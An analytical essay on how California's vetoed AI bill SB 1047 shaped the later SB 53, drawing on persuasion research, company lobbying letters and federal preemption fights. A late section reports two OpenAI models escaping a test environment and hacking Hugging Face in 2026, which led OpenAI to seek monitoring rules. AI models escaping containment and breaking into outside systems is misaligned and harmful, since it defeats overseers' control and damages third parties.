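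It helped that SB 53 avoided what Li had disliked most in SB 1047. It had no new liability for developers and no shutdown requirement, and it kept a plan for public computing, which fit her call for more public investment in AI. Wiener could have made those changes without the report, and the bill still used the kind of threshold she had called arbitrary. But because Li's name was on the recommendations, opponents of a second bill could no longer make much use of her earlier criticism.

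Wiener also used the report to promote SB 53. His office announced the July amendments in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Senator Scott Wiener's office, 2025), whose full title describes the measure as based on the recommendations of the "Governor's Working Group". In testimony transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener reminded a legislative committee that Newsom had accepted that the risks behind SB 1047 were real and had convened the experts as part of the veto. If Newsom vetoed SB 53, he would have to explain why he was rejecting a bill based on his own experts' advice.

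Newsom could have vetoed SB 53 too. The expert group had not endorsed any bill, and he could have argued, correctly in some respects, that SB 53 carried out its advice badly. But he had already committed himself in public, which would have made a second veto more awkward for him than the first. When the final report came out in June, three weeks before Wiener's amendments, he thanked the experts for an "important report" in the California Governor's Office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

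### Would there have been a report without a veto?

The expert report appears to be the most direct link between SB 1047's defeat and SB 53. Newsom created the group that wrote it as part of his veto, and Wiener used the report to expand his bill. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* gives much the same account and credits the group with helping to lay the groundwork for SB 53.

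Newsom could have asked the same people for advice even if there had been no bill to veto, since he already had a relationship with two of the three institutions. The Daily Californian (2023) reported that an executive order in September 2023 set up a formal partnership between state agencies and the AI institutes at Berkeley and Stanford that Chayes and Li helped to lead. The partners held a summit in May 2024, four months before the veto. Newsom's announcement of the working group described it as building on this partnership, which both Chayes and Li said they looked forward to continuing. He has kept seeking outside advice, announcing new partnerships with technology policy experts in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (2025).

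This history makes it quite likely that Newsom would have consulted Li and Chayes about AI at some point, but not that they would have written this report in time for the 2025 session. The earlier partnership was about the broad effects of generative AI and how California could stay ahead. The summit was about how the state could best use the technology, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (2024). Neither was a request for rules on frontier developers. SB 1047 had forced Newsom to confront the question of such rules, and by vetoing the bill while agreeing that the risks were real, he gave himself a reason to answer it soon.

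The report is therefore good evidence that SB 1047 made a transparency law more likely by the end of 2025. The increased likelihood came from Newsom's veto and the promises he attached to it, although the bill would not have reached him without Wiener's campaign.

It supports the necessity claim much less, because Wiener had wanted developers to disclose their safety plans since 2023 and Newsom was already signing AI disclosure laws in 2024.

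## Did refusing a large request make the smaller one easier to grant?

Vetoing SB 1047 may also have made Newsom psychologically more willing to sign SB 53. People who have just refused a large favour are more likely to agree to a smaller one, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face effect. Newsom similarly refused a demanding bill from Wiener and signed a milder one a year later. But the evidence for the effect comes mostly from experiments in which strangers asked students for a few hours of their time, and a governor deciding on a bill is in a very different position.

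### The experiments

Robert Cialdini and colleagues described the technique in 1975. Their assistants asked students on the Arizona State University campus to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. They first asked some of the students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week for at least two years, and asked about the zoo trip after the students refused.

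The researchers ran three experiments, each with an extra group to test a different explanation. In the first, the assistant described both favours to this group and asked whether they would do either. In the second, the extra group heard the large request from one person and the small one from another. In the third, the extra group's first request was about as small as the zoo trip, to test whether people were simply giving in to persistence.

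Each group had at most about two dozen students, so a larger test was overdue. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the third experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021). They approached 410 people at the University of Cologne, about three-quarters of them women. The rates in the table below come from excerpts of their paper on Hypothesis (2021), a website where readers annotate documents.

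The last row comes from Terrier, Joule and Marfaing's *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request* (2011). They asked 168 women at a French university to help a charity every weekend for a year, and then for a single Saturday. In two groups, the person asking also commented on refusals while making the large request.

| Experiment | Agreed after refusing a large request from the same person | Agreed when they heard only the small request | Agreed in other conditions |
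|---|---|---|---|
| Cialdini and colleagues, first | 50% | 17% | 25% when they heard about both favours and could choose either |
| Cialdini and colleagues, second | 56% | 32% | 11% when a different person made the small request |
| Cialdini and colleagues, third | 54% | 33% | 33% when the first request was also small |
| Genschow and colleagues | 51% | 38% | 30% when the first request was also small |
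| Terrier and colleagues | 52% | 29% | 31% when the requester called refusal understandable; 74% when she or he called it hard to understand |

In the second experiment, people who had first heard a large request from somebody else seemed less willing to help than people who had heard no earlier request. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that refusing a large request makes a smaller one easier to grant only when the same person makes both and visibly backs down.

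The effect also appeared in Cologne, but the gap between the two main groups was 13 percentage points rather than 21. The true gap may be slightly larger, because the researchers left out people who had agreed to the large request, and most of them would presumably have gone to the zoo too.

### A small effect with many conditions

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also find a modest effect. The newest, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), reports a correlation of r = 0.14 between refusing a larger request first and agreeing to the smaller one, across 89 comparisons. The correlation with doing what they had agreed to do was r = 0.08, across 53 comparisons. If half of all participants agree and the groups are of equal size, an r of 0.14 means that 57% agree after refusing a larger request and 43% agree without one. An r of 0.08 means 54%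 and 46%.

An earlier meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and colleagues had similar results (University at Buffalo, 2012). It found an effect of r = 0.126 on agreeing to a request, but the effect on following through, r = 0.052, was too small to distinguish from zero. Some people who agree to help don't turn up, but this matters less for a governor, because signing a bill both grants the request and carries it out.

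Terrier and colleagues list conditions for the door-in-the-face technique to work, drawn from earlier reviews that include two meta-analyses by Daniel O'Keefe and Scott Hale. The same person should make both requests face to face, for the same beneficiary and a cause that helps others. The technique can also backfire with people who think less concretely, according to UT Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013).

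For the two bills, the most important condition is the time between requests. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), an early meta-analysis by James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon, found that the technique worked only when the second request came soon after the first. In 1975, Arnie Cann and colleagues had found that the effect disappeared if they waited seven to ten days. Feeley's 2012 analysis, however, found no statistically significant difference between immediate and delayed requests, although the effect was reliable when there was no delay. The delays in such studies are typically minutes or days, so we can't learn much from them about a delay of a year.

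### Why would a refusal help?

Cialdini and colleagues explained the effect as reciprocal concession. When the person asking moves to a smaller request, the other person feels obliged to concede something in return by agreeing. The main rival explanation is perceptual contrast, in which a two-hour trip seems short to somebody who has just been thinking about a two-year commitment.

The effects of concession and contrast are hard to separate because any retreat from a large request to a smaller one produces both. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) illustrate this with the comic-strip couple Blondie and Dagwood. Blondie asks to keep a new hat, dress and shoes, and when Dagwood refuses, she asks to keep only the hat. She has made a concession, and the hat also costs much less than the full outfit.

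Contrast alone does not easily explain the original results. Few of the students who heard about both favours agreed to the zoo trip, even though they could compare the two. Even fewer agreed when a different person made the second request, although those students could also compare the favours.

The evidence on whether larger concessions produce larger effects is mixed. An early meta-analysis by Edward Fern and colleagues found that they did not, which is a problem for Cialdini's reciprocity theory. In *Is the Door-in-the-Face a Concession?*, Feeley, Fico and colleagues found the opposite in three sets of past experiments, with correlations of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.68 between the size of the concession and the size of the effect. They took this as support for reciprocity. But a larger concession also creates a sharper contrast between the two requests, so their result fits the contrast theory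 too.

A third possibility is that people feel guilty about refusing to help, or want to repair the impression they made. This would explain why the effect almost vanished in France when the person asking said that refusing was understandable. It also fits a finding by Kyle James Tusing and James Dillard, in *The psychological reality of the door-in-the-face it's helping, not bargaining* (2000), that people were more likely to see the situation as a request for help than as a negotiation.

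### Does any of this fit the two bills?

Only Newsom had refused anything. The legislature had passed SB 1047, so door-in-the-face cannot explain why it passed SB 53.

The comparison fits Newsom better. Wiener wrote both bills, both were meant to benefit the public, and the second was an obvious concession. Wiener also publicly criticized the veto rather than treating it as understandable, which is closer to the French condition in which 74% agreed.

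There are also signs that Newsom felt he owed people something after the veto. Wiener said in October 2025 on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast about AI and law, that veto messages usually take up a page or a page and a half, and that this one was the longest he had ever seen (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). The message's friendly tone and promises could mean that Newsom felt bad about saying no, but they could also mean that he expected criticism.

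The delay fits this explanation much less well. Wiener did not propose new transparency requirements until more than nine months after the veto. Any guilt or sense of obligation that lasts for minutes in a campus experiment would have had to last all that time, through the other events of Newsom's 2025.

Perceptual contrast could have lasted longer than guilt, because journalists, lobbyists and legislative staff kept reminding Newsom of SB 1047 by comparing SB 53 to it. He could see that SB 53 was milder without remembering how he had felt in September 2024.

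SB 1047 also differed from the first request in these experiments, which researchers choose because almost nobody will grant it. Wiener's bill had already won large majorities in the legislature, and he told Frazier and Rozenshtein that polls, including one run jointly by supporters and opponents, put public support close to 80%. Frazier doubted that polls about AI mean much, since most people know little about the subject, but the votes in the legislature still show that the request was not outlandish.

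Newsom may not have needed much persuading to accept the smaller request. The *50-Year review* found that the technique raises agreement more when few people would have agreed without it. Newsom was already signing AI disclosure laws in 2024. If he would probably have signed a transparency bill without first vetoing a liability bill, the veto could have made only a small difference.

The negotiations of summer 2025 resemble the experiments more closely than the two bills do. Wiener, who had asked for the audits and the larger fines, visibly gave them up within weeks, just before the final votes. But there is no public record of Newsom refusing the stronger version, and a legislator who drops provisions to get a bill signed may simply be bargaining.

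The foot-in-the-door technique fits the delay better. Someone who first agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon found an effect of r = 0.17, which did not depend on how much time had passed between requests. Newsom's promise to work on legislation could have been the small first step. The match is still loose, because he volunteered the promise rather than agreeing to a request separate from the bill.

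### Can a governor be treated like a student?

The students who were asked to go to the zoo had to face only the person asking, while Newsom had to consider technology companies, advocacy groups, members of Congress and his own political future. Wiener's concession might have made Newsom feel obliged to Wiener, but it would not have stopped a company from campaigning against the bill. Newsom also had sixteen days to decide and a professional staff to help him, whereas the students had to answer on the spot.

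Reciprocity still matters in politics, perhaps more than it does between strangers. Governors and senior legislators need each other's help year after year, and a governor who gives an influential senator nothing can expect trouble from that senator later. But ordinary bargaining explains this without the door-in-the-face effect. If Tusing and Dillard are right that the students thought they were being asked for help, the experiments are weak evidence about what happens when two politicians know they are negotiating.

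Wiener's record with Newsom in 2025 is another reason to doubt that the signing of SB 53 needs its own explanation. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that the governor had signed every one of his bills that year, which had never happened before. Newsom may have been unusually well disposed towards him, or Wiener may have become better at judging what Newsom would sign, perhaps partly because of SB 1047. Either would have helped SB 53 even if Newsom felt no obligation to accept one AI bill after refusing another.

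### Did SB 1047 make SB 53 look moderate to everyone else?

A demanding proposal can also change how third parties see a milder one. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, and it can occur even if no one has refused the first request or feels obliged to grant the second.

Herbert Haines developed the idea in his work on the American civil rights movement. *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) examines donations to the major civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Outside funding for moderate groups grew as other parts of the movement became more radical. Haines argued that this was partly because white donors came to prefer dealing with the moderates. He also recognised that radicals can have the opposite effect by discrediting the whole movement.

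Support for civil rights was growing for many reasons, so cause and effect are hard to prove from that movement's history alone. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the other group had radical aims, and whether it used radical tactics such as destroying property.

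Radical tactics by the other group increased support for the moderates. The moderates behaved the same way in every condition, but they seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more. Radical aims did not have this effect.

That last result weakens this explanation of SB 53. The two bills made different demands, but Wiener used the same tactics for both, introducing a bill, negotiating over it and asking people to support it. The experiments also involved two separate groups, whereas the same senator introduced both bills. By 2025 SB 1047, the more demanding bill, was no longer under consideration, so nobody could support SB 53 in order to stop it, though they could worry that a similar bill might return.

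The Assembly privacy committee and Anthropic were among those who compared SB 53 with SB 1047. Frazier, who told Wiener that he disagreed with him on many of these issues, said the effort to learn from SB 1047 reflected well on the legislative process. This is a small sign that a sceptic warmed to Wiener because of how he approached the second bill.

People may have compared SB 53 with an exaggerated version of SB 1047, which would have made the newer bill look milder than a comparison of the texts would. Wiener said opponents had described a bill that was "way bigger and more expansive" than the real one, and that some supporters had read their own hopes into it.

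SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047, so people would describe it that way even if the earlier bill had not changed their opinion. Showing a radical flank effect would require finding people who supported SB 53 but would have opposed the same text if SB 1047 had never existed. The votes offer only a rough test, because SB 53's extra support in the Assembly could be a response to what was in the bill rather than to the comparison with SB 1047. That comparison did not win over the business groups that still objected to SB 53 in September.

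The earlier fight also did Wiener some harm. He found it "exceptionally painful" and said he had lost supporters over it. Frazier reminded him that critics had accused his side of holding secretive meetings and listening to only one part of the safety debate. Wiener rejected this as conspiracy thinking, but such accusations could have made a second bill harder to pass, which would be a negative flank effect.

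### Did Wiener plan to lose?

Door-in-the-face can work even if the person asking sincerely wanted the first request granted. For Wiener to have used it as a tactic, though, he would have had to introduce SB 1047 expecting a refusal, with something like SB 53 as his real goal, and the evidence is strongly against this.

According to Wiener, SB 1047 grew out of dinners and salons with people who worked at AI companies or had founded startups. They worried that safety depended on promises nobody could enforce. He said he had expected a "typical tech regulation bill" with some opposition and negotiation, and had not foreseen the scale of the fight.

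He also said he tried to find out early what opponents would accept. When he published his outline in 2023, he texted the link to investors and senior technology people, including both likely supporters and likely critics, and got so little response that "you could hear a pin drop". Before introducing SB 1047, he sent a draft to several people, some of whom called it reasonable and later opposed it. The bill got little public discussion for about three months after he introduced it, until a few large accounts on X attacked it.

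Wiener gave this account after he had won, and a politician who had planned a retreat would be unlikely to say so on a podcast. His actions in 2024 are better evidence. He repeatedly amended SB 1047, including its shutdown requirement and its treatment of open-source models, which others can download and modify. If he had wanted Newsom to veto the bill, he would have had little reason to make it easier to sign. He would also have been taking an odd risk, because Newsom might have signed it.

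Wiener does not seem to have planned SB 53 in advance either. He said that after the veto he started with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047 and waited for the working group's report before deciding what else to add. He could not have known in early 2024 that Newsom would set up the group. By his account, two of its leaders had opposed SB 1047 and the third was more sympathetic, so he could not count on a favorable report.

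Wiener explained that SB 1047 was a liability law and "that didn't fly", so SB 53 became mainly a transparency law. This is evidence that he learned from the refusal, which could have helped SB 53 whether or not the refusal changed how Newsom felt. What he learned also led him to start with the smaller request in 2025, whereas the door-in-the-face technique would have meant starting with the larger one.

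## Why did AI companies oppose the second bill less?

Technology companies campaigned loudly against SB 1047 but much more quietly against SB 53. If the first fight made them more willing to accept a law, then SB 1047 helped SB 53 regardless of how Newsom felt about vetoing the earlier bill.

On each bill, though, some companies were in favour, some asked for changes, some opposed it and some kept quiet. Silence is the hardest position to interpret, because a company can let its trade association object on its behalf. The Nation (2024) reported that some AI companies did this during the debate over SB 1047.

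### Positions on SB 1047

Trade associations opposed SB 1047 early. In a May 2024 letter, the software industry association SIIA and its allies complained that the bill dealt only with developers' liability and discouraged open-source work (SIIA, 2024). They wanted California to wait until the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had finished its work on AI safety.

Meta followed in June, when its executive Rob Sherman wrote to Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", since nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests it required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also thought it put unrealistic obligations on companies that release open models. Google wrote in July to complain about "harsh penalties, tied to unreasonable foreseeability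 and liability provisions", according to Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener a much longer list of objections on 2 August. It opposed the civil liability, the shutdown requirement, the penalties for perjury and the audits, for which it said no agreed standards existed. It argued that the bill would also cover startups, because many of them already spent more than $100 million on training. It also objected to regulating developers at all, arguing that American technology had prospered because the law usually applied only when a company offered a product to consumers.

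OpenAI objected for different reasons. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that risks such as biological weapons were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation (OpenAI, 2024). The letter did not mention liability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom the next day that the bill was premature and duplicated federal work.

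Of the companies that wrote letters, Anthropic came closest to supporting SB 1047. It had first told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it, and they adopted many of its suggestions. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom, also on 21 August, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden. It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, the short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not ask Newsom to sign.

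Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said on 26 August that California "should probably pass" SB 1047, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). He called it a tough decision that would upset some people.

### Positions on SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, after the audits had been removed from the bill. Anthropic (2025) said that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. Amodei told KQED that he had thought SB 1047's central idea was good but worried about having to comply with "all these precise tests".

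This description of SB 1047 is harsher than the one Amodei gave at the time. In August 2024 he wrote that the amended bill required each company to adopt a safety protocol "whose details are up to them". The later description fits the bill that Newsom vetoed less well than it fits the early drafts, which would have let a new state agency issue detailed guidance.

Amodei had also warned in 2024 that transparency was not enough, because companies could publish very weak safety plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He wanted stronger incentives as well, possibly through liability. SB 53 created no new liability for harm, but Anthropic endorsed it anyway. It wanted later improvements that would make developers give more detail about their tests and let regulators update the rules. The September amendments had just taken such a power away from the Attorney General.

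OpenAI did not endorse the bill. On 11 August 2025 its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom asking for a different approach. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It also proposed exempting small developers from rules that larger companies could bear more easily. The letter did not name SB 53, but CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists OpenAI among the bill's opponents.

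Lehane's proposal would have defeated much of SB 53's purpose. The European code requires companies to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, so Californians could have gained little new information. The final law moves slightly towards his request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules if they are at least as strict as California's.

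Meta was warmer towards SB 53 than it had been towards SB 1047 in 2024. Its spokesman Jim Cullinan said that the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation and that SB 53 was "a step in that direction", though it could be better, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. Google took no public position, the San Francisco Public Press found, and Anthropic was the only company to support the bill publicly. xAI therefore did not publicly endorse SB 53, though Musk had favoured the stricter SB 1047.

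Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime* quotes the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, as saying that states should target harmful uses of AI and "not dictate how technologists build technology".

Several trade associations also kept up their opposition, including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, according to Gizmodo. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for changes instead. In a joint letter that the Assembly privacy committee reprinted, they asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before paying a penalty, and that the bill make clear that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified.

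| Company or group | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable (21 August) | Endorsed it (8 September) |
| OpenAI | Opposed (21 August) | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance, without naming the bill (11 August) |
| Google | Opposed (July) | No public position |
| Meta | Opposed (June) | Partly favourable, but no endorsement (September) |
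| xAI | Musk in favour (26 August) | No public endorsement |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed (2 August) | Opposed |
| Trade associations | Opposed (from May) | Some opposed, others opposed unless amended (September) |

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and none of them endorsed SB 53 before it became law. They mostly moved from public opposition to silence, faint praise or private lobbying. Transformer reported that opponents were this time making their case in Wiener's office more than in newspaper articles.

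The private lobbying had some success. Gizmodo, citing Politico, wrote that companies would have to disclose less detailed information than before, and that the technology industry was partly responsible. The companies may have been quieter partly because they were getting some of what they wanted.

### Did SB 53 simply cost the companies less?

The companies' 2024 letters can be used to test whether they opposed SB 53 less because it burdened them less. If so, each company should have softened its objections where SB 53 left out provisions it had complained about, and kept objecting to those that remained.

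The companies' responses to SB 53 roughly matched how far it addressed their objections to SB 1047. Google had complained about penalties and liability, and it took no position on SB 53, which had small fines and no liability for harm. Meta had complained that SB 1047 relied on standards that did not exist. SB 53 sets no standards for safety tests, and Meta commented on it somewhat favorably. Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's short reporting deadlines, its checks on cloud customers and the state's role in audits. SB 53 as amended had no such checks or audits, and it gave developers 15 days to report most incidents. OpenAI had objected that a state was regulating a national matter. SB 53 was still a state law, and OpenAI was still looking for a way around it.

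Andreessen Horowitz is only an apparent exception, because McCune's complaint in 2025 repeated an objection from the 2024 letter that no transparency bill could meet, that the law should regulate how people use technology and not regulate its developers. SB 53 had dropped nearly everything on the firm's long list of objections, and its new revenue threshold spared most startups from the main duties.

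The Chamber of Progress is harder to fit into this explanation. In 2024 it was among the groups that worried about liability, according to Transformer. *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes one of its analysts complaining in September 2025 that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". SB 1047 had penalised tangible harm and the group had opposed that too, so some opponents would probably have found a reason to object to any bill.

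SB 53's lighter burden therefore explains much of the change among the large developers, and this explanation does not depend on SB 1047, because a bill with the same terms would have burdened them just as little in early 2024. But Wiener would then have had to guess which provisions they minded most. When he circulated his outline in 2023, he heard almost nothing back, and the detailed objections arrived only once he had a bill that might pass. Amodei wrote in 2024 that SB 1047's supporters had underrated the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". By 2025, Wiener had letters describing those burdens.

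### Were the companies already doing what SB 53 required?

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In July 2025 the European Union published its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Transformer reported that most frontier companies except Meta had signed it by September.

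A company that has already made voluntary commitments gives up little if the law requires it to keep them. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to turn such commitments into law, and Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did.

The timing weakens this explanation. According to Anthropic's letter, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety frameworks in August 2024, yet Google and OpenAI still opposed SB 1047. Companies can also use existing commitments to argue against a new law. Kwon cited OpenAI's voluntary commitments and the Seoul Declaration, a statement by the governments at the summit, when he argued for leaving the matter to the federal government. Lehane made a similar argument a year later, citing the European code.

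The responses of Meta and OpenAI are also evidence against the idea that the European code made companies more relaxed about California's bill. Meta was friendlier to SB 53 than OpenAI was, even though OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code.

The frameworks help explain why a transparency bill placed little burden on companies, but they were nearly as good a reason to accept the transparency parts of SB 1047. The larger difference in 2025 was that SB 53 left out the earlier bill's burdensome parts. Some companies had no framework in August 2024, as Anthropic's letter mentioned, and the frameworks may have mattered more for them. Publishing one for the Paris summit would have given these companies less to fear from a law requiring it.

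None of this required SB 1047. On 21 May 2024, the same day the California Senate first passed SB 1047, the companies announced their Seoul commitments at a summit organised by the British and South Korean governments. The Code of Practice comes from a law that the European Commission proposed in 2021.

### Did they prefer a mild law to another fight?

This explanation depends on SB 1047 much more than the others do. After a liability bill passed both houses by wide margins, companies might have decided that a transparency law was the best outcome they could expect. SB 53 would let legislators say they had acted, and it might ease the pressure for more regulation for a few years. The September text also gave companies a small direct benefit by stopping cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

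No company said that fear of a worse bill was why it opposed SB 53 less. That is only weak evidence against this explanation, since admitting the fear would have weakened a company's bargaining position. The endorsements are stronger evidence against it. Anthropic, the only large developer to endorse SB 53, had also been the most comfortable with SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta had more to fear from a second liability bill, and so more reason to settle for SB 53, but they did not endorse it.

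Many opponents seem to have fought SB 53 early, although it was mild, because they expected it to lead to stricter rules. Albergotti wrote that AI companies opposed the bill as the first step down a slippery slope. Lehane had warned Newsom against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that began as a fairly simple requirement and later led to long court battles over new construction.

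A stricter law in California had also become less likely, because Newsom had just vetoed one. The more urgent threat came from New York, where the legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a similar bill with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. SB 53 could not stop New York's governor from signing it. The wish to avoid a second SB 1047 may explain some of the companies' silence in 2025, but their actions provide little evidence of it.

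### Had the money and lobbyists gone elsewhere?

AI companies may also have opposed SB 53 less because they were focusing on elections and federal policy. In August 2025 the industry launched two super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Meta set up one for California. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, backed the other, Leading the Future. Some companies had also been pushing for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which would have blocked SB 53 and every similar state bill.

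But there is little sign that any company withdrew from Sacramento to pay for this. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist there in the spring of 2024, according to KQED. In the year to August 2025, it hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party, according to Transformer, citing Politico. That makes sense for a company that needs to influence a state run by Democrats. Meta's new committee was also aimed at California. The industry seems to have increased its political spending in the state and changed the form it took.

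The new committees probably had little effect on SB 53. They appeared only a few weeks before the final votes, and they influence politicians mainly by helping or threatening them at the next election. In the Assembly, where every member faced an election in 2026, only seven voted against the bill. Newsom was a more promising target. Jim Steyer, founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the Sacramento Bee that the governor "needs money from the tech industry", as Transformer reported. Newsom still signed the bill.

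The industry might have built this political operation without SB 1047, because legislators in many states were proposing AI laws. But SB 1047 probably added to its motivation, since the bill needed only the governor's signature to become law. In that case, SB 1047 made later bills harder to pass by helping to create better-funded opponents.

### OpenAI changes its mind

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Two of its models had escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and SB 53 had not required the company to report it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's LinkedIn post, which called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety". OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another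 organisation's security. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

The company went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced its support for four more California bills that had passed the legislature. One would set up a process for approving organisations to assess AI risks independently, and another would regulate AI auditors. He also said that OpenAI supported independent audits in a bill under consideration in Massachusetts. Whoever had wanted audits removed from SB 53 a year earlier, one of the largest developers now supported outside checks.

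Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company did not back the bill until Newsom had signed it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, called OpenAI's statement of support "a little funny".

The new position may be self-interested. OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays", and a law could impose the same burdens on its competitors. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared makes systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could create a "moat" against newer companies, though he added that the protections might also be necessary. The effect on newer companies would depend on which developers California's new duties covered. If the duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, like the main duties in SB 53,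 most startups would be exempt.

Self-interest does not explain the timing very well, because OpenAI could have sought the same advantage in 2025. Transformer reported that Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, suspected at the time that the company's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". A company with only that aim would not have endorsed four more bills in one day. Lehane says OpenAI reconsidered some of those bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. The Hugging Face breach had also made it much harder for the company to argue that the existing rules were enough.

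OpenAI asked for national rules in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but its view of what states should do in the meantime changed considerably. In 2024 Kwon wanted states to focus on matters such as data centres, deepfakes and bias in hiring. In 2025 Lehane wanted California to defer to federal and European arrangements. By 2026 he wanted states to agree on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt, an approach he calls "reverse federalism".

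OpenAI, at least, changed its position. It came to support SB 53 after the bill became law, then backed stronger versions in New York and Illinois. It asked California for a stricter law only after the Hugging Face breach, which was unrelated to SB 1047. The change may not extend to liability, the part of SB 1047 that Google and Andreessen Horowitz disliked most. OpenAI's proposals of August and September 2026 would require developers to monitor their models, secure them and notify any organisations the models break into, but they do not include new liability for the damage.

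## Did the federal attempt to block state AI laws help SB 53?

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate rejected it on 1 July, and a week later Wiener expanded SB 53 from a modest bill into a transparency bill. If the Senate vote helped him advance it, SB 53 resulted partly from a federal dispute that had little to do with SB 1047.

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states from making rules on some subjects. Lawyers call this federal preemption. Congress usually preempts state rules to replace them with national ones, but the 2025 proposal would have suspended state AI laws without putting any federal rules in their place.

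### The ten-year moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee published the first text of the proposal shortly before a committee meeting on 13 May 2025. It would have blocked the enforcement of state AI laws for a limited time, as Zweifel-Keegan explained in *Policy analysis*. Republicans put it in the budget bill that contained much of President Trump's domestic programme. They used a procedure called reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, but the bill's provisions must affect federal spending or revenue. The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May.

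A ban on enforcing state laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied his version to broadband grants. The text his committee released on 5 June linked the ten-year pause to $500 million in new grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Under this version, California could in theory have kept enforcing its AI laws by giving up its share of the grants, whereas the House text left states no choice. Critics thought the wording put more than the $500 million at risk. One told The Texas Tribune (2025) that states would have to choose between protecting consumers and extending broadband to rural areas.

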